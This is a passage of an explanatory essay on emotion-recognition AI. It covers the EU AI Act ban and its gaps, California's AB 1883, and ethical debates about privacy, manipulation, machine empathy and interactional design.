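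The rules for schools are similar. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a list from a German regulator, includes AI that monitors the attention of students or teachers, which would cover the headbands in Jinhua. This is a broad reading of the ban, since attention is not obviously an emotion. But CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives emotion detection in an online language course as an example of a use the ban does not cover. Picard's computer piano teacher, which monitors the pupil's face for frustration, would apparently be allowed in an app at home but not in a music school.

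Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers emotions and intentions, whereas the ban mentions only emotions, and that the Act does not distinguish emotion from mood. It is also unclear whether the definition covers personality. A company like Retorio could argue that "agreeableness" is neither an emotion nor an intention, although its software estimates it from the same faces and voices that emotion recognition uses.

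Recital 44 of the EU AI Act gives the reasons for the ban. It cites limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, almost the same tests that Barrett and her colleagues applied in their 2019 review. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and pupils. Without that second reason, it would be hard to explain why the ban covers workers and pupils but not shoppers, since emotion recognition is no more reliable for shoppers.

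Travellers have even less power when dealing with a border guard, yet the Act does not ban emotion recognition at borders. It classifies lie detectors and similar tools for migration authorities as high-risk. A system like iBorderCtrl could therefore return if its developers met the requirements for that category by documenting it properly, testing it and keeping a human guard in charge.

### One call centre, three tools

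The Commission's examples of banned uses include a call centre scoring its agents with software that estimates anger from the voice. The call centre could still use the software to train agents if it kept the results from the human resources department. However, the Act's text contains no such exception for training, so a cautious company would not rely too heavily on it. A prompt that appears when an agent sounds tired is safer, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion.

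The same company may use the same software on its customers, because a caller is neither at work nor at school, but it must tell callers that the system is operating. The agent's voice is also on the line, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* stresses that companies need safeguards to prevent the detection of workers' emotions. Even if the software infers only customers' emotions, a manager could use it to score agents indirectly, by ranking them by how angry their callers are at the end of a call. An agent who handles complaints would then rank poorly through no fault of their own.

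Finally, the company might run its employees' chat messages through a language model that looks for resentment. This falls outside the ban because written text is not biometric data. (Typing rhythm probably is, since it is a behavioural characteristic.) The gap matters more now than when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, because language models have become very good at interpreting words, which are a better guide than tone to whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. An employer can therefore avoid the ban by switching to a method that may well reveal more.

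The EU's data protection law still applies to the messages, and the AI Act classes AI tools for managing workers as high-risk whether or not they use biometric data.

### Dates, delays and fines

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's penalties since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the Act's other rules, including the duty to inform people, took effect on 2 August 2026. This duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, but it doesn't apply to systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

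The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses, alongside tools for recruitment and managing staff. Developers of such systems must manage risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation of May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

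One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. A company in the EU that scores its customers' emotions must tell them so, but for at least another year it does not have to meet the Act's requirements for accuracy and testing.

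### The United States, Britain and China

The United States has no federal ban on emotion recognition. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse their video interviews, explain how it works and get their consent. An applicant who refuses may not get the job. Only a handful of states make employers disclose electronic monitoring of their staff, according to Tech Brew.

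California went much further on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". It also forbids them to collect data from employees' nervous systems. Since the bill sets no date, it should take effect on 1 January 2027. It defines surveillance tools to include anything that collects communications, so it covers the written messages that the EU left out. But it protects employees, defined as people an employer employs, so applicants are probably not covered.

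| Use | EU AI Act | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring agents' emotions from their voices | Illegal, with medical and safety exceptions | Illegal, with a safety exception |
| Scoring callers' emotions from their voices | Legal if the company informs them; high-risk rules from December 2027 | Outside the law |
| Inferring employees' emotions from their messages | Outside the ban; high-risk rules for managing workers from December 2027 | Illegal |
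| Inferring applicants' emotions from video interviews | Illegal | Probably outside the law |

The penalties are very different. California's is at most $500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 200 agents, the company would owe up to $100,000, which a large employer could treat as a running cost. Courts can also order employers to stop the violations and may award punitive damages.

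The bill was broader when legislators introduced it. An analysis for the California Assembly described its targets, which then included inferring things from the way a worker walks, as "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable practices". The versions in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that legislators later removed the limits on gait analysis and facial recognition, along with employees' express right to sue, but kept the ban on inferring emotions through every round of amendments. Another measure in the same package stops employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

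Britain has no specific ban and relies on general data protection and equality law. Employers must show that monitoring is fair, necessary and proportionate, which is difficult for a system that may not work. In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, warned organisations about emotion analysis, and a deputy commissioner said the technology might never work. Such warnings can deter cautious companies, but the case for or against a particular system is still argued only after somebody complains.

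China's main privacy law treats biometric data and all data about children under 14 as sensitive. Organisations need a specific purpose, strict necessity and separate consent to process such data. Rules on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025 deal with identifying people, so they do not mainly address cameras that score expressions without identifying anyone. The government also sees a use for emotion recognition, since its draft rules on companion chatbots would require companies to assess users' emotions. In Jinhua, the outcry that ended the use of the headbands depended on someone filming the class.

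## Whether machines should be designed to read or respond to emotion

In her 1995 report, Picard recalls a student asking whether affective computing was a topic "better left unexplored by humankind". She was then thinking of machines that recognise or induce emotion, and she answered that there was nothing wrong with either. The worst that could happen, she thought, was that somebody would use them to manipulate people's emotions maliciously. Films, music, marketing and politics already manipulate emotions, for good purposes and bad, so she saw no reason not to use computers to understand such manipulation better. She was much more worried about computers that might act on emotions of their own.

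Her answer shows that influencing someone's feelings is not wrong in itself, but machines may still add something new. A film director cannot tell that one viewer has just lost a job and change the next scene accordingly, whereas software on that viewer's phone might. Wanting to understand manipulation is a reason to study it in a laboratory, not to sell products that make it easier.

Picard also proposed a safeguard that she called "affective symmetry". About ten years earlier, she and her colleagues at Bell Labs had tried out crude videophones and found that they wanted to see the image of themselves that the other person saw. She argued that computers that read people's emotions should likewise show them what they are reading. Users could turn the display off, though she guessed that they would leave it on. The display would help developers find errors and could show people who are often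 misunderstood how they come across. If computers ever had internal emotional states, those should be visible too. In *2001*, the crew could then have seen HAL's fear as soon as it learned that they planned to turn it off.

This is a good rule, and an employer who hides emotion scores from staff breaks it. If staff could see their scores, they could at least dispute them, though they still could not refuse to be measured. A display that reads "angry" also shows a computer's guess, which the user may come to believe, whereas the videophone showed Picard what she looked like.

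### The 1997 chapter and Sloman's review

Picard's 1997 book has a chapter called "Potential Concerns". The table of contents listed by the bookseller TextbookRush includes sections on privacy, lie detection, the supposed objectivity of computers, centralised recognition and control, who is responsible for an emotional computer, and whether it could have rights. According to MIT News, one concern that came up in a 1997 talk she gave was that activists might campaign for computers as others do for animals.

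Tuschling and Weber-Guskar think the privacy questions have become more urgent as sensors have spread, while some of the others are dormant. Picard asked, for example, whether robots should be able to hide their modelled emotions, and whether they should have fast, fear-like reactions to protect them from danger. Engineers have since given a robot intended for Mars a kind of "fear" that makes it cautious. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar see this as an owner looking after an expensive tool, which does not imply that anyone has a duty to the robot.

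The philosopher Aaron Sloman reviewed Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing* in 1999. According to Mediamatic, he credited it with a "bold vision" that would inspire some readers and irritate others. His main complaint, as Del Pin (2020) reports in *Resenha do livro Affective computing, de Rosalind Picard*, was that Picard described emotions in several ways and left the definition ambiguous. Picard replied that the review did not capture "the flavor of the book", but granted that he raised interesting points as well as potential misunderstandings.

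Sloman's complaint matters because "computers need emotions" could be true if an emotion is a mechanism for setting priorities and false if it is a conscious feeling. Elsewhere he also objected to concluding from patients like Damasio's Elliot that decision-making depends on emotion. A flat battery stops both a car's horn and its engine from working, but the engine does not need the horn to start. Brain damage could similarly impair both emotion and decision-making without one depending on the other. If Sloman is right, the case for machines that deal with emotion has to rest more heavily on what they can do for people.

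### Help for people who cannot easily ask for it

One argument for building such machines is that they could help people who have difficulty showing their feelings or whose feelings others misread. Those around them cannot watch them all the time. If a machine could notice what they feel, and somebody could then help, refusing to build it would leave them worse off. Picard's best example is Jodie's wristband, which gave her evidence that pacing calmed her.

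One of Picard's students, Kathi Blocher, built a system for autistic children aged three to seven. The children watched short videos and picked up a stuffed dwarf to indicate which emotion they thought each one showed. Several of them got better at this within the program. It was much less clear whether they also got better at understanding their families, and learning to match dwarfs to cartoons does not necessarily teach a child how to respond when a sister is crying.

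The 1995 report's discussion of learners draws on Barry Kort, who mentored children and volunteered at Boston's Museum of Science. He thought learning began with curiosity and often passed through confusion, frustration or anxiety. Some pupils then gave up, while others reached an "Aha!". Picard wrote that the best human teachers know frustration usually comes before quitting and can redirect the pupil in time. A teacher with thirty pupils will miss some of those moments. *Automated empathy in education*, from Education Data Futures, describes Picard's later work on a computerised "learning companion" meant to support a child's own efforts.

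One objection to designing machines to read emotion is that a simpler tool would often be enough. A tutoring program can count wrong answers or offer a button marked "I'm stuck", and neither requires a camera. This objection is serious in the case of pupils who will press the button, but not in the case of pupils who are too embarrassed to press it or people who cannot identify what they feel.

Kort's account also suggests that if frustration sometimes comes just before the "Aha!", a tutor that gives a hint at every frown will spoil some discoveries. Picard's imagined tutor tried to minimise distress. That aim is reasonable when a pupil is about to quit but less so when the pupil is nearly there, and the two cases might look the same on camera.

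Poor accuracy matters less when software gives pupils hints than when it is used in hiring, because an unnecessary hint wastes only a few seconds. Picard made a similar point in 2003, when she compared emotion to the weather. People have names for blizzards and tornadoes but not for most ordinary combinations of wind, temperature and humidity. Her group had therefore shifted its focus from states like "joy" to distinguishing how people behave when things are going well with a computer from how they behave when it annoys them. Such a system could be useful without naming an emotion, and if the result was uncertain, it could ask the user how things were going.

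Picard (1999) wrote in *Affective Computing for HCI* that some machines are useful as rigid tools and should stay that way, rather than be designed to read or respond to emotion.

### What a person chose not to show

People normally have some control over who knows how they feel. Someone who is furious in a meeting can keep a straight face. According to the privacy argument, software that infers the anger takes away that control, even if it never shares the result. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar think it is even worse if the software detects something the person is unaware of or does not want to think about, such as emotions connected with a trauma.

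Information can also become revealing long after someone agreed to share it. *Physiological Data* (2024) gives the example of heart rate variability, which on its own indicates little more than the condition of the heart. If a company combined it with a record of what the wearer was reading online, it could estimate their private reactions to each page. Someone who bought a watch to track their fitness would then have revealed their feelings about a politician. Many of these estimates would be wrong with today's sensors, but wrong estimates can also harm people, for example by listing them as supporters of a politician they don't support.

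By 2003 some critics were calling any attempt to detect a user's emotions "the ultimate breach of ethics". Picard replied that if your boss yells at you, it is surely not wrong to notice his anger, or to calm him down by giving him new information. She conceded that the answer might be different if you detected his anger secretly and had bad intentions.

Her example is persuasive because the boss wants you to know. Inferring anger from a pulse with a watch is different from hearing a shout, because people don't use their pulse to communicate. Many cases fall between the two. A pupil frowning over a piano may not mind the teacher noticing, but may mind very much if a parent gets a weekly chart of the frowns.

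The designer of an emotion sensor decides which emotions it recognises, who can see the results and what they can do with them. In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (2004), Picard and her student Carson Reynolds proposed settling these questions in an "ethical contract", an idea they took from contractualism, the theory that moral rules rest on what people could agree to. Users reported significantly more respect for their privacy in systems with such a contract than in a control system.

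This is encouraging, but it measures how respected people felt, which a company could also improve with a reassuring contract it did not keep. Consent means less if people can lose their jobs by refusing. It is also hard to consent in advance to revealing something about yourself that you do not yet know.

Who sees the results of emotion detection may matter more than whether software produces them. In a 2020 report for Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and campaign groups, Gretchen Greene discusses access to the results of depression detection. A patient might get treatment if a result goes to a doctor, but lose their insurance policy if the same result goes to an insurer. Stark and Hoey (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue that data about emotional expression are as sensitive as medical records, though companies rarely treat them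 that way.

### Using a mood against someone

People decide differently in different moods, so a seller who can tell when a customer is lonely, tired or elated can choose the moment when that customer is most likely to say yes. According to the manipulation argument, this greater influence will sometimes harm customers because their interests often conflict with the seller's.

Picard's 1995 reply, that manipulation is already everywhere, does not address the point about timing. She gave a better reply in her 2003 article, which pointed out that people often change their own and each other's moods in ways nobody objects to, such as playing music to cheer up a friend, or eating chocolate or exercising to cheer themselves up. Her group built a music player on this principle that learned, partly from skin conductance, which songs calmed the wearer and which energised them. It would try to energise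 the wearer only if the wearer had asked it to, directly or indirectly. The same sensor and software could instead detect when a wearer was low and then play an advertisement for something comforting. Both uses need equally good recognition, but they differ in who chose the goal.

Picard also wrote in 2000 that customers would soon catch on if a customer-service agent kept expressing understanding but never fixed anything. But she thought a program that acted as a supportive friend might remain effective even if it solved none of the person's problems. The second case now looks more important, because companion chatbots offer friendship, which doesn't require them to fix anything.

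Companies can also influence emotions without recognising them in any individual. In a study published in 2014, Facebook researchers and academics changed the news feeds of almost 690,000 people for a week. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words in their own, a difference of about one word in a thousand. The public anger was mostly about Facebook experimenting on users without asking them.

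Stark and Hoey conclude from such experiments that a company can test two versions of a page on many people and keep the one that gets the stronger reaction, without knowing why it works. The company learns little about any particular person, since the reaction also depends on circumstances it cannot see. Restricting emotion recognition would therefore stop only some kinds of manipulation.

### Machines that act as if they care

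A program that prints "That must feel lousy" has no concern for its user, though listeners usually take those words as a sign of concern when a person says them. According to the deception argument, the program therefore misleads its user, which is wrong even if the user enjoys it. Robert and Linda Sparrow raised this objection in a 2006 article about robots in the care of older people, who may be lonely enough to want to believe in a robot's affection.

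The obvious reply is that the machine can be honest about what it is. Klein's sympathetic program, which got people to keep playing a dull game, had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Another of Picard's students, Tim Bickmore, instead used an animated character to encourage people to exercise. It talked with them over a month, asked how they felt and occasionally showed concern in its words and movements. It was also open about its limited abilities. Bickmore compared it with a character that discussed the same exercise goals but didn't try to build a relationship.

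Users doubted that the character had feelings or really cared. Yet after a week, and again near the end of the month, they rated it significantly higher for liking, trust and the feeling that it cared about them. Picard took this as evidence that even limited emotional skills can improve people's experience of a machine, especially over a long period.

Both sides can cite this result. These users had not been fooled in the ordinary sense, just as people who cry at a film don't believe the actor has died. But telling people the truth did not remove the effect, so a notice that a chatbot is not human may satisfy a regulator and still leave the user just as attached. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attachment leads to. It seems fine for a chatbot to encourage somebody to take a walk, but not to urge them to pay for another month because the character would miss them.

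Some philosophers have drawn a different conclusion. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar cite Mark Coeckelbergh's discussion of whether people should include devices that imitate emotion perfectly among the beings that matter morally. Including them would reverse the objection, since the danger would then be treating the machine too coldly. It would also make moral status depend on appearances, which a company could produce on purpose.

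A device can also deceive people by hiding a human. The law professor Frank Pasquale, in Real Life's *More Than a Feeling*, describes a Medicare programme in which talking cartoon cats and dogs, operated remotely by workers, soothe older Americans. The cartoon conceals a worker who may well be concerned about the patient.

### Emotion as something people make together

All four arguments share the assumption that a feeling already exists inside the person, for a machine to detect or miss. Kirsten Boehner, Phoebe Sengers, Kristina Höök and other researchers in human-computer interaction have questioned this since the early 2000s. They called Picard's approach "informational" because it turns emotion into data for a computer to process. In their own "interactional" approach, emotion develops as people act, respond to each other and interpret what is happening, and it depends on their culture.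 Stark and Hoey explain that the designer's job in this approach is to support people's emotional lives, with much less emphasis on tracking and measuring them.

Picard's report gives the example of waiting for a colleague who is badly late for an important appointment. You waver between worrying that something has happened to him and wanting to kill him. When he arrives, you may respond with rage if he looks carefree and with relief if he looks miserable. A sensor could have detected strong arousal throughout the wait, but if it had reported "anger" after twenty minutes, it would have named an emotion you had not yet settled on.

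Anna Ståhl, Höök and their colleagues built a system on these lines called the Affective Diary, which they described in 2009. The user wore an armband that recorded movement and skin conductance, while a phone collected text messages and photographs and logged which other phones were nearby. In the evening the user loaded everything onto a tablet computer, which displayed the day as a row of blob-like human figures. Each figure's posture reflected how much the user had moved, and its colour ran from blue to red as arousal increased. The figures had no emotion labels. Users could write notes beside them and change a figure's posture or colour if it seemed wrong.

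Four people used the diary for several weeks. One saw a reddish figure in it for the time when she had met a man she liked. She explained that she had been both happy and sad, because they saw each other so rarely, and that she could not really show it. The armband had measured her arousal, and she identified the emotions herself. Two of the four learned something about themselves from patterns in their reactions.

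A label of "happy" or "sad" would have been half right about that meeting and might have discouraged her from thinking further about it. Letting users change the figures also gave them the final say, which Jodie did not have when her friend doubted her. But the test had four participants and could not show whether their interpretations were correct, since people can invent a convincing story about a red blob.

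The approach has drawbacks. A diary that does not interpret its data cannot wake a sleepy driver or tell a teacher which pupil is about to quit. It is of little use to people who cannot interpret their own reactions, who are central to the argument from usefulness. It takes time every evening, and nobody can compare two such systems with an accuracy score. It also shares some of the problems of the informational approach, since the designers still chose to turn sweat into colour, and anyone who obtained the recordings could run a classifier on them.

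### How a theory of emotion changes the risks

Stark and Hoey argue that designers make an ethical choice, often without realising it, when they choose a theory of emotion. The theory determines which data they collect and what they think the data prove. It also affects whether a person's own account or the machine's output is trusted when the two conflict.

Suppose a job applicant frowns during a video interview and says afterwards that she was perfectly calm.

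| View of emotion | How a system built on it would treat the frown | Risk to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotion theory | As a sign of anger that she could not fully hide | The employer discounts her denial, or takes it for a lie |
| Behavioural ecology, which treats expressions as social signals | As a move in the conversation, with no conclusion about her feelings | The employer may still judge her manner |
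| Appraisal and related theories | As something to explain from her goals and the situation | The system needs to know a lot more about her life |
| Emotion as felt experience | As less important than what she says she felt | She may not know, or may have a reason not to say |

The descriptions of the theories follow Stark and Hoey, while the frown example and most of the risks apply their argument. Stark and Hoey are most critical of basic emotion theory. If expressions reveal emotions involuntarily, a trained observer can claim to know someone better than that person does. They compare this with physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from appearance, and point out that nineteenth-century writers used supposedly readable emotions to rank races. A defender of the theory could fairly answer that a passing emotion is not a character trait, but a recruiter who rejects the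 applicant as "an angry person" is treating the emotion as a trait.

Stark and Hoey also discuss BayesACT, a program that predicts which emotions are culturally appropriate in a given situation. Researchers are testing it in aids for people with dementia, where knowing what usually upsets people could help. Because it predicts typical reactions, it will be wrong about people who are not typical, and it could encourage others to see them as abnormal. Hoey helped develop BayesACT, but he and Stark apply this criticism to it too.

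The choice of theory is only part of the risk, however, since an employer could use even the most sophisticated theory to decide whom to dismiss. Stark and Hoey want authorities to examine every system that deals with human emotion more closely, whatever its use. That would give a music player the same priority as a lie detector. It would be more sensible to start with the systems that can harm people the most.

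### Professional rules and calls to stop

The field has adopted some rules of its own. In recent years ACII has required researchers to include an ethical impact statement in their papers. In 2024 the engineering body IEEE published standard 7014, on ethical considerations in "emulated empathy", which covers systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotional states. Picard's group says in MIT Media Lab's *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments* that AI should remain "subordinate to and in service of human values".

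Andrew McStay and Pamela Pavliscak published a more practical checklist for companies in 2019. According to Stark and Hoey, five of its fifteen items deal specifically with emotion. In two of these, McStay and Pavliscak remind developers that physical display is only one part of an emotion and that past expression does not always predict future feeling. Unusually for such a document, they also suggest that people refuse to join projects they consider unethical, or leave the organisation. Stark and Hoey approve of much of this, but they think developers need to work out what experts' disagreement about emotion means for their product, not just acknowledge it.

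These measures can make people think about harm earlier, when a design is easier to change, but none of them is a law. ACII can reject a paper, but it has no power over a company that never submits one, and a developer can ignore the IEEE standard unless a customer or regulator requires it. The measures are also designed on the assumption that the work will continue.

The AI Now Institute called for a ban on emotion recognition in important decisions, and the EU has banned it in workplaces and schools. Stark and Hoey ask whether it is ever right to offer such systems to the public while scientists disagree about what the systems measure. Better science could, in principle, resolve that objection.

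Pasquale's objection to affective computing would still apply if the science improved. He rejects the idea that critics should help engineers "fix" it, for instance by removing racial bias. Once a database lists somebody as "angry", other people act on the entry whether or not it is true. People also learn to behave in the way the system rewards. In his example, a series of police killings leads people to approach officers with extreme deference. Software comes to treat this as normal and begins to give suspects "obedience scores". Anyone who is merely polite then looks defiant and is in more danger than before, even if the software measures each person's deference with complete accuracy.

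His example is imaginary, and it is not an objection to every use. A pupil under no pressure to please a piano tutor has little to fear from such a spiral. But the example shows why removing bias, which many engineers see as the main ethical task, would not satisfy everyone.

### If recognition were perfectly accurate

Suppose a device could always tell what a person was feeling.

| Concern | What perfect recognition would change |
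|---|---|
| Innocent travellers flagged, applicants misjudged, higher error rates for some groups | These errors would disappear |
| Help for people who struggle to communicate | The case for building the device would be stronger, at least for people who want the help |
| Privacy | The harm would be greater, because nobody could keep a feeling to themselves |
| Manipulation | A seller could choose the right moment more reliably |
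| Deception | Nothing, since a machine can know exactly how someone feels without caring |
| Pressure to feel or act a certain way | It would increase, because people could no longer satisfy an employer by faking a smile |

The first row covers most of the evidence against today's products, and engineers have reason to work on it. But a perfect device would give border guards, employers and advertisers more power over people than they have now. An employee today can say that the software is wrong, and will often be right. If the device were perfect, the employee would have to argue that the employer had no business knowing, which is a harder argument to win against someone who has already seen the result.

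Boehner, Sengers and Höök would object to this supposition. If an emotion depends partly on how people later interpret it, there is sometimes no complete answer for a device to find. While you waited for the late colleague, for example, the most accurate reading would have been that you had not yet decided whether to be angry.
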